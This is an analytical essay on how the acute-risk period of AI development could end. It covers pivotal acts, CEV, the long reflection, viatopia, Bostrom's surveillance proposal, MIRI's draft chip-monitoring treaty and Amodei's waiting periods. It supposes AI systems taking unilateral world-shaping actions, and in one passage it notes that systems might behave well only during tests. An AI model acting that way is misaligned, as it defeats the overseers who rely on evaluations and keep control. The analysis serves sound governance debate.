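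This plan leaves the danger in place while the emulated researchers work. Somebody outside may still launch a fatal AI system, so the project needs a large lead and must finish quickly. If an outsider comes close to destroying the world, the emulations or their new AI system will have to intervene, or persuade the world to step back without deceiving or manipulating anyone. Advocates admit that this is asking a lot. Supervision would also be difficult, because the emulations would age 27 years between daily meetings with their overseers.

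Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, would rather have many people and institutions bring about such a change through many separate acts.

### Soares's case for acting without choosing

Nate Soares of MIRI set out the moral case for the plan in his essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI. None exists, so he thinks the job will fall to whoever happens to be able to do it, and he expects a committee would do it badly.

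But he also considers it morally imperative that this small group not decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent, and that the same is true of any modern company or nation. The group should therefore end the danger before it makes any lasting decision, take its time afterwards, and hand the question of the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth. An immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would not be adequate.

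Soares thinks the most likely outcome by far is that people fail at alignment and everyone dies. If they succeed, he feels fairly good about the handover.

One argument for stopping the danger first is that science has often solved problems that looked very difficult, and would then have plenty of time to work on this one. But science does best where mistakes are easy to see, as when a rocket explodes, and a bad process for choosing the future might look successful for centuries. Having plenty of time is also an assumption, because a group with no outside rivals can still have rivals within it.

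Soares adds that alignment researchers have already made progress on how to hand over the decision, and that the problem "doesn't seem that tricky" because there are so many indirect approaches. The history of the best-known approach, coherent extrapolated volition, is less encouraging, because one prominent version contained a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for years.

He also expects the difficulty of the task to select the right people. Anyone who can align a powerful AI system and end the danger without killing everyone must be unusually competent and sane, and he thinks such people are more willing to give up power. This argument would be more persuasive if the people who solved the technical problem also gave the orders. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs did not decide where to drop them, and a government could seize an AI project on the day it succeeded. People who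 want to rule also have an extra reason to try to build such a system before anyone else does.

Soares argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they froze their present morals, and would prefer to leave room for growth. That is probably true. But a dictator can want his own values to grow and still not want anyone else's to count. He could reflect at length, with excellent advisers, and never consult his subjects. Also, someone who believes a creed is final would not see freezing it as a loss.

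Soares reports that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future, and that they take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. He thinks a cynic would not have predicted this. But a cynic might well have predicted it, since these researchers did not yet have the power to shape the future and gave up little by having modest aims. They also may not be the ones who get that power.

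These reasons may justify some hope about particular people, but nobody knows who will be in charge. Soares suggests a better standard than good character when he writes that, if people do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. As it stands, the two-stage plan fails that standard because nothing in it compels the group to hand over control.

Rob Wiblin raised a similar worry when he interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in 2026. He doubted that a group with a monopoly on power would maintain a liberal, pluralistic process that existed "purely at their pleasure". MacAskill answered that such a monopoly looks less likely than it once did, because people can see powerful AI coming and can act to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. His colleagues' best guess is that automating AI research might compress about five years of progress into one, though they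 put the chance of a much larger leap at perhaps 10% or 20%. If this is right, tyranny is less likely, but the plan is also harder to carry out, because it depends on somebody having a big enough lead to act alone.

### Whether stopping everyone is already a way of ruling

Suppose a company disables every rival AI project in 2035 and promises to make no lasting decisions. The next year a government asks permission to build a medical AI system that could also design weapons. In 2038 two countries go to war, and the stronger one will win unless the company intervenes. In 2040 poor countries ask for a share of the wealth its AI system is producing. The company could refuse every request to stay neutral, but each refusal would help some people and hurt others. By 2060 its choices would have shaped the world even if it had never issued a law.

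Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that this is a matter of degree, since a group that forbids one thing leaves people freer than one that plans their lives. That is a good reason to keep the act narrow. But the same group would decide which projects were dangerous, judge its own decisions and own the only AGI, and nobody outside it would set its rules or be able to remove it. The plan would be easier to defend if, from the first day, outsiders had the final say on what counted as dangerous and could enforce their decisions.

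### Handing over to a long reflection

If the group does mean to give up the decision, it needs something to give it to. Ord and MacAskill propose the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice*, Ord places it after existential security and before a final phase in which humanity achieves its potential. He wants people to be confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology.

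Estimates of how long this would take vary enormously. Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes figures from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes another interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. He would also like different societies to try different ways of life, with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better.

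Hanson's first objection is to the enforcement this would need. Stopping nuclear wars or pandemics means preventing a few exceptional events. But most irreversible change comes from millions of small choices that happen to push in the same direction, and after a few decades their combined effect is extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination, which he thinks would deserve the name "world government". Ord hopes to avoid a world government, and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough for security.

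Hanson also objects that people in the reflection would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the regime might last forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed to spend 10,000 years on a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop.

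A reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to values, arguing that Hanson has little use for a process meant to make the future good by present human standards because he doesn't particularly want that outcome. This may explain why he sees little benefit in the reflection, but it doesn't answer his point about the downsides. Someone who cares a great deal about human values should be especially worried about a regime that might shape those values and never end.

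A better reply is that Ord's proposal, as he words it, asks for reflection only before bold and irreversible actions, so other change could continue. A ban on settling other star systems would require watching launch sites, but people could otherwise live, trade and argue as they liked. This milder version would lose some of the benefit of reflection, though, because languages, religions and family life would go on changing in ways nobody had chosen. After a thousand years, the people deciding humanity's future might have values that nobody today would recognize. Preventing that drift would probably require heavier enforcement.

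*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the pause might also make people worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce. Without such tests, ideas might spread because they are pleasant to believe or useful for shaming opponents. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at others' expense, so they would use moral arguments to fight over resources. The essay concedes that a ban on growth is its own reading of the proposal. Its evidence is also thin. It cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which it says produced no great advance that the author knows of, and compares universities unfavourably with private firms. Still, people protected from every consequence of their mistakes could find it hard to tell good ideas from popular ones.

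### Handing over to a second AI system

Yudkowsky proposed a different recipient in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). After the emergency, people would build a sovereign AI system and give it the goal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. If a friend asks for orange juice and you have only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade, because your friend would probably want it if they knew there was no orange juice. CEV applies the same reasoning to all of humanity. The system would act only so far as most people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it would stop people from being killed but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

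CEV is attractive because people can agree on the method before they know the result. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to run an experiment. Arbital therefore presents CEV as something a whole project could promise to attempt with its second AI system, after the first has removed the immediate threat. CEV is much too complicated to be the first system's goal.

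The details have been harder to work out than the outline suggests. In one version, delegates for different people's wishes bargain as if in a parliament, and if the talks fail, one of them is chosen by lottery to be dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to this rule. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% would create a heaven. If ordinary people value heaven at +1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100, their expected value when the talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the cruel 1% everything in return for a promise not to build hell.

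Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV. The episode is relevant to Soares's confidence that handing over the decision is not very tricky. It also supports waiting, since critics eventually found the flaw before anyone had built anything that contained it.

If the builders look at the AI system's conclusions before letting it act, they might catch a fatal error, but they might also wrongly overrule the result. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks, for example, might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. One proposed compromise would let one person see the conclusions and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Another would give the project's contributors a veto, based on what their better-informed selves would want. These checks might prevent a disaster, but the veto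 would also give the contributors a special say over the future, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

Another reason CEV fits badly with reversibility is that it replaces people's consent with a prediction of what they would consent to. If people in 2100 hated what the AI system was doing, the system might predict that wiser versions of them would approve, and carry on. They could end the arrangement only if the system predicted that those wiser versions would want to end it too.

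### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader goal than the long reflection. He calls it *viatopia*, a society that can steer itself towards a nearly best future even if it does not yet know what that future is. He compares it to higher ground that lost travellers can sensibly head for before they know which way to go next. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives a short list of likely conditions for viatopia. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, the research organization where he works, gives a longer list that he calls provisional.

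| Conditions suggested in 2025 | Nearest conditions suggested in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is very low | Catastrophic risk is very low |
| Many possible futures remain open | A wide variety of futures remains possible |
| Thoughtful, reflective processes make the major decisions | People are able and motivated to reflect, better arguments win over time, and decisions help people realize what they value |
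| Many moral points of view can flourish | No separate condition |
| Not listed | Material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology |
| Not listed | Coordination to avoid war, and the ability to gain from trade |
| Not listed | Enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures |

The last condition raises the lock-in paradox from MacAskill's earlier book again, because somebody has to make the open society hard to overturn. In the 80,000 Hours interview he calls this "lock-out", meaning that people lock in a process they have deliberately left open. His example is a rule against settling other star systems before 2100. The rule would itself be a large decision, but it would keep the first settlers from claiming everything ahead of later generations.

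The 2026 list no longer mentions a variety of moral views, and it has no condition about how power is distributed. A reader commenting on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a footnoted version of the same essay, points out the second omission. That omission matters a great deal if a pivotal act has just given a few people unusual power.

In the footnotes, MacAskill also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. By this definition, a society could count as a viatopia even if a dictator were about to make an irrevocable choice with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of a worthless one. Its expected value would be 60% of the best feasible outcome, although nobody could correct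 a mistake after the choice. MacAskill leaves some room to avoid this result. Someone who thinks a good future must come about by a fair process can value the dictator's success less, and his alternative definition requires a very high chance of a nearly best outcome. But anyone who wants reversibility would have to add it to his main definition.

Another reader, Wei Dai, doubts that people could meet the conditions about reflection. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks meeting the conditions would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. That standard may be too high, since courts and scientific journals work tolerably without a settled theory of good reasoning. But they also revise their judgements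 constantly, which a single decision about the whole future would not allow.

MacAskill no longer thinks this stage must take very long, because superintelligent AI could do a huge amount of thinking quickly. A faster reflection would need less enforcement, which partly answers Hanson. But if AI systems complete in a year the equivalent of a debate lasting centuries, most of the ten billion people who could have taken part in the longer debate will only hear the result.

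### Pressure from inside the group

*A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* describes how removing rival projects could fail to give everyone time, even if the first stage went perfectly. In its scenario, a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence launches a limited AI system, which uploads them, permanently removes the threat from competing projects and keeps them calm and sane. They can launch a sovereign AI system by majority vote. They can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement has harmful side effects.

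The group has tried each new enhancement on only a quarter of its members. The members with the latest one realize that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. The changed members therefore have a reason to push for immediately launching whatever popular design is available, before anyone has studied it thoroughly. They are also the group's most capable members and probably its most persuasive. They might be excellent at building what they aim for and still miss a flaw in the aim, much as engineers who can put a person on the moon may be poor at predicting how the project will affect society.

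The scenario is elaborate, and its author admits that every added detail makes it less likely. The changed members might also confess. But the scenario is meant to refute the claim that a successful first stage guarantees enough time, which requires only one coherent example.

A second version needs no strange technology. Ordinary people control the limited AI system, and launching a sovereign requires a two-thirds vote in a referendum. A large majority favours one design, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority may decide to launch while it still has the votes.

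An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose the majority has 70% of the vote and loses half a percentage point a year, so that it drops below two-thirds in just under seven years. If its members value their own design at 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and whatever follows a missed chance at 0.6, they should launch at any risk of failure below 40%, though nobody with unlimited time would accept a risk near that level.

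The two-thirds rule eases the pressure, though, because the shrinking majority could still block its opponents until they reached two-thirds themselves, about 73 years from the start. In the seventh year it therefore faces a long deadlock rather than defeat, which leaves time to look for a compromise. If life during the deadlock were good enough for members to value it at 0.9, they would accept only a 10% risk of failure. Making the interim pleasant would reduce the temptation to end it too soon. It would also make Stocker's question harder to answer, because people with comfortable lives and no outside threat may see little reason to end it at all.

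### What would end the interim

None of these proposals states clearly when the waiting should stop. Soares advises the group not to rush, but doesn't say how it would know it had waited long enough. Ord asks for sufficient confidence but doesn't settle who would judge it. Arbital recommends CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI system with a complicated goal, and overconfident builders would pass that test more easily than careful ones. A viatopia has no fixed length, and its members might disagree about whether they had reached it.

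The omission benefits whoever holds power in the meantime. If a group promises to hand over power when humanity is ready, nobody can ever prove that it has broken its promise. Before acting, the group could make a firmer promise by publishing the conditions that would oblige it to hand over power and giving outsiders the means to check them. It would also have to give someone the power to enforce that promise, and do so before acting, while others still had something to bargain with.

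## Monitoring AI development until set conditions are met

Governments could try to end the acute risk period by monitoring AI development, stopping whatever looked dangerous, and announcing *exit conditions* in advance. An exit condition is a fact about the world that must hold before the authorities lift a restriction. The best-known argument for monitoring on this scale concerns technology in general rather than AI.

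### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck, not careful policy.

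Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which making an atomic bomb takes only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, governments could have closed the physics departments, but the banned physicists would have guessed the reason and some would have revealed it. Governments could then have confiscated glass and batteries, but many cities would have burned first. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors live with paid informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

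Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

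An example with invented numbers shows how effective the policing would have to be. If one adult in ten million wanted to destroy civilization, there would be about 600 such people. If each had a 1% chance per year of getting the weapon and trying to use it, the world would face about six attempts a year. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about one every 17 years.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says a period of vulnerability can end either because people can afford protection against the dangerous technology or because they lose the ability to build it. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A monitoring regime designed to end only once there is effective protection would then never end, even if everyone running it was honest.

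### Watching everyone

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers.

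Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year, a price he thinks the technology might soon reach. He adds that the benefits to ordinary policing might then be worth more than the system cost. At the 2022 rental price that Finnveden and colleagues used, monitoring someone with as much computing power as a human brain would have cost nearly $90,000 per person per year. The tags would need much less computing power, since most of what people do is easy to classify as harmless.

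Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building it creates a risk of tyranny even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests designing the system so that it works only if several independent parties consent, and so that each official sees only the information a task requires. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely overall, by preventing frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis. Even if it made tyranny more likely, he thinks the protection might be worth that risk.

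The safeguard would work better against a corrupt official than against a united government, because parties that were independent at the start could later fall under the same control. The argument for building the system in calm times assumes that a crisis would otherwise produce one, and a government could use the same assumption to justify almost any new power. Mass surveillance meant to catch every technology that could destroy civilization would also have no natural end, since there might always be another one left to discover.

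Bostrom also mentions more limited measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting made-to-order DNA to a few supervised companies. Monitoring one technology requires watching far fewer people, and it could in principle end once it has achieved its purpose.

### A treaty that watches chips

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI is a draft treaty from MIRI, whose founders' ideas underlie the two-stage plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) until it could be done safely, which they think might take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and acknowledge that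 governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. Nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it, so the draft uses the number of operations as a rough substitute. It measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues describe all the numbers as best guesses.

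| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) | Banned |
| Adding more than 10^23 operations of training to a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed only after inspectors from both the United States and China approve it |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
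| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together or on one fast network | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that would make general AI more capable, cheaper to train or easier to hide | Controlled or banned |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about three times the permitted number of operations. The limit on chips complements the limit on training, since 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

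Countries would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites, and would then send the coalition an updated register every 90 days. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure the power a site consumed, or repeat a calculation to check that the site's owner had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. People could keep using existing AI services, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

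The research rules would bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, which might include better training methods or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials could interview people who used to work on the banned subjects and track their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced systems.

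Under the draft treaty, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre, even in a country that never signed the treaty.

This monitoring would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, because the coalition would mainly watch data centres, chip factories and several thousand specialists. Whether it could stay that limited depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to build.

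### Why the limits would tighten

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a cluster just below the limit could produce a more dangerous system each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its limits at the same rate.

| Years after the treaty begins | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | Largest permitted training run, in operations |
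|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

By the third year, anyone who owned a single H100 would have to hand it over to a monitored site. By the fifth, the limit would be about 65 trillion operations a second, which some gaming computers can already exceed. The largest legal training run would then be smaller than runs that had needed no approval when the treaty began.

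Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for wanting to ban research, a step they call "normally a bad idea".

If the halt might last for decades, the ban has to stop nearly all progress in every country, including progress by people working alone with pencil and paper. If the operations needed fall by a factor of g each year, a limit of 16 chips shrinks to one chip after ln 16 / ln g years. At the historical rate of g = 3, this takes two and a half years. If the ban slowed progress to g = 1.5, it would take almost seven years, and at g = 1.1 it would take 29.

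Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would lower the safe limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with no warning. A completely different way of building AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would be useless.

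The table may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the draft's starting limits leave some margin below the level Scher and colleagues consider dangerous. The coalition might let that margin shrink for a while before tightening any limits. But nobody knows how large the margin is, and they already mention that the coalition might have to lower the chip limit to eight.

In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues concentrated on stopping new training because they thought existing AI systems were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research very much. But by November 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A coalition that began work now would also have to check what people were doing with existing models. Scher and colleagues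 warned that this would be more invasive and said they did not know how difficult it would be.

The draft lets the Director-General, who runs the coalition's technical body, change the limits on training, chips and research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approves it. The Director-General could in principle use this power to loosen a limit, but an emergency will almost always be a reason to tighten one.

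Monitoring could become entrenched even if nobody wanted power. Each improvement in training methods would give honest officials a good reason to inspect smaller computers and question more people. If the danger stayed the same while more people gained the means to cause it, a treaty about data centres could gradually turn into something like Bostrom's panopticon.

### How the treaty could end

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues point out that such treaties do not always last forever. But if governments cannot agree on whether to continue, this treaty would stay in force, whereas one with an end date would lapse.

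An Executive Council governs the coalition, and its first members are the United States and China. Amendments to the treaty take effect when all Council members agree. The technical body can also change the limits, but any Council member can veto the change. Other countries may suggest amendments, which the Council can ignore. Every three years the Council must invite all parties to a conference to review how the treaty is working, but the conference cannot change or end the treaty.

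Either China or the United States could keep the restrictions in place even if every other country wanted to lift them. The two governments could also agree to lift every restriction and build superintelligence together, and the other parties would have no vote to stop them. The draft treaty allows the Council to add members, which might solve the second problem but would make the first worse, because each new member could block the end of the treaty.

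A country that wants to leave on its own must give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year, it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under the coalition's supervision. By leaving, it would lose most of its AI industry and its invitation to the review conferences. The main prohibition would still apply to it, and it would still be exposed to protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

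Leaving is made this hard because, if it were easy, the first country out could race to build superintelligence, and others would have to follow. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bombs despite sanctions. They also list ways to make leaving even harder, such as having each great power install switches that can shut down the other's chips, or designing chips to stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

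The same clause would be much harder to enforce against a great power. If the United States or China withdrew and refused to surrender its chips, the other could enforce the treaty only by risking a war between nuclear powers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had unlimited duration, but it lost its force after the United States withdrew in 2019. Kenya or Brazil would thus find it hard to escape the draft treaty, while the United States or China could easily destroy it. A designer would want nearly the reverse, since those two are the members most able to build superintelligence.

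The treaty could also end because leaders stopped trusting it. Scher and colleagues expect that governments might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of scrapping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they scrapped the treaty, the restrictions would end when the danger was greatest, a clear case of wrongful release.

### Who decides that a condition has been met

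Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest some exit conditions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
- The world has set up a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

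World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. None of this appears in the articles of the draft treaty, and the details remain open to debate. The draft therefore wouldn't oblige anyone to lift any restrictions, even if every condition were met.

The draft requires any country that takes a protective action, such as an air strike, to state publicly the conditions under which it will stop, and to stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. It has no similar requirement for ending the treaty as a whole. By default, the Executive Council would decide when the danger had passed, which leaves the decision to the same two governments that ran the restrictions and benefited from their control over everyone else's AI.

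Gathering the evidence would be difficult even for impartial judges. Alignment methods that work on small systems may fail on superintelligence, and the treaty forbids building the larger systems needed to test them. The coalition could help by authorizing bigger training runs for safety evaluations, and the global project could move forward in small steps, pausing for study after each. But Scher and colleagues believe that some alignment problems will appear only once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, the last step would always be risky, however long the track record before it.

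Each condition that negotiators add, however sensible it looks, also makes it more likely that the restrictions will never end. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being met within 50 years, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all four listed conditions is then 41%, and adding the three about society reduces it to 21%. The true chances would be higher because the conditions would probably be correlated, since a world that solved alignment might also be good at cooperation, but each added condition would still reduce them.

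Experts may not agree even after decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Some of this disagreement comes from missing facts, which research can supply. The rest comes from different views on how to reason about an event that has never happened, which another 20 years of data might not change. The draft has no rule for lasting disagreement, so the restrictions would stay in place.

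The treaty would also affect who belonged to the group whose agreement it required. After 30 years of a ban on teaching and publishing, almost everyone who understood the most advanced methods would have learned them inside the coalition. People who thought the ban was pointless would have had little reason to join, and those who stayed would lose their jobs if the ban ended. They might also be the only people who knew how dangerous the methods were. Outsiders could not easily tell whether they stayed cautious because of what they knew or out of habit.

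Negotiators could reduce these problems by writing measurable conditions into the treaty and naming an independent body to judge whether they have been met. They could also decide in advance what would happen if that body reached no verdict for, say, ten years, such as a small, supervised increase in the training limit. However, developers would train AI systems to satisfy the conditions, and some systems might behave well only during the tests.

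### Scientific consensus and public consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has two simpler exit conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

The condition about scientists resembles MIRI's and raises the same difficulties. The condition about the public instead concerns who has the right to accept a risk on everyone's behalf, so it could block the release of a technology that every expert considered safe. Under the MIRI draft, however, the two governments could lift the restrictions without asking their own citizens or those of other countries.

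The statement is a short appeal and doesn't specify how to measure public support. A worldwide poll would give India and China more than a third of the weight, while requiring a majority in every country would let any small state veto the decision. Public opinion is also easy to influence, especially for a company or government that already has very persuasive AI systems. It can change too, but a decision to build superintelligence may be irreversible, so the public might be unable to withdraw consent it later regrets.

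Requiring both conditions protects well against ending monitoring too early, because scientists and the public would both have to be mistaken or deceived. But it also makes monitoring more likely to continue after it should have ended. If researchers learned to build safe superintelligence but the public remained afraid of it, people would go on dying of diseases it could have cured. Someone who believes the public has a right to refuse may not think it wrong to continue monitoring in that case.

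### Waiting for weeks instead of decades

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a much lighter restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that stopping or pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the benefits of AI, fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and thinks companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. He outlines a law for the most advanced developers that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development.

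Amodei's main proposed limit on speed is a waiting period, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their successors so quickly that people lose control of the process.

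A waiting period doesn't need anyone to certify that the danger has passed, so disagreement among experts cannot prolong it. But for the same reason, it provides no assurance of safety. After a 90-day wait, the company may go ahead whether or not anyone has learned how to control the new model. If the agency keeps extending the wait until it is satisfied, the rule becomes an open-ended restriction that an official must decide to end, which again raises the question of who should judge whether the danger has passed.

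Another part of Amodei's plan works more like an exit condition. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Judging one model at a time is easier than judging whether superintelligence in general is safe, and a mistake about an early threshold might be correctable. The thresholds would have to be close together for this to help, because a large jump in capability between two of them would leave no chance to learn from the smaller mistake.

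Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. They found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. By this estimate, the wait alone would gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

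Anthropic has adopted an even shorter wait of 14 days, which it describes as an experiment. In the same model, this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied to everyone. The Straits Times reports that the company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, makes a rougher estimate. He assumes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, so six waits of 14 days would give people 84 extra days of life. He objects most strongly to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

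A delay of a few months could still be valuable if researchers were about to find a permanent solution. Otherwise the risk returns when the delay ends. Amodei's proposal is easy to reverse mainly because it restricts so little. The MIRI draft restricts enough to prevent a catastrophe if it works, but nobody knows how to guarantee that the restrictions would end.

### The charge of regulatory capture

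David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses now use.

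As Parekh describes the plan, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt at first. But AI is getting cheaper to build, which creates a dilemma for whoever drafts the law. If the law sets a fixed capability threshold, small companies will cross it within a few years and face the costs Sacks describes. If the threshold rises with the frontier, small companies will be free to build systems as dangerous as the ones that made the law seem necessary. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

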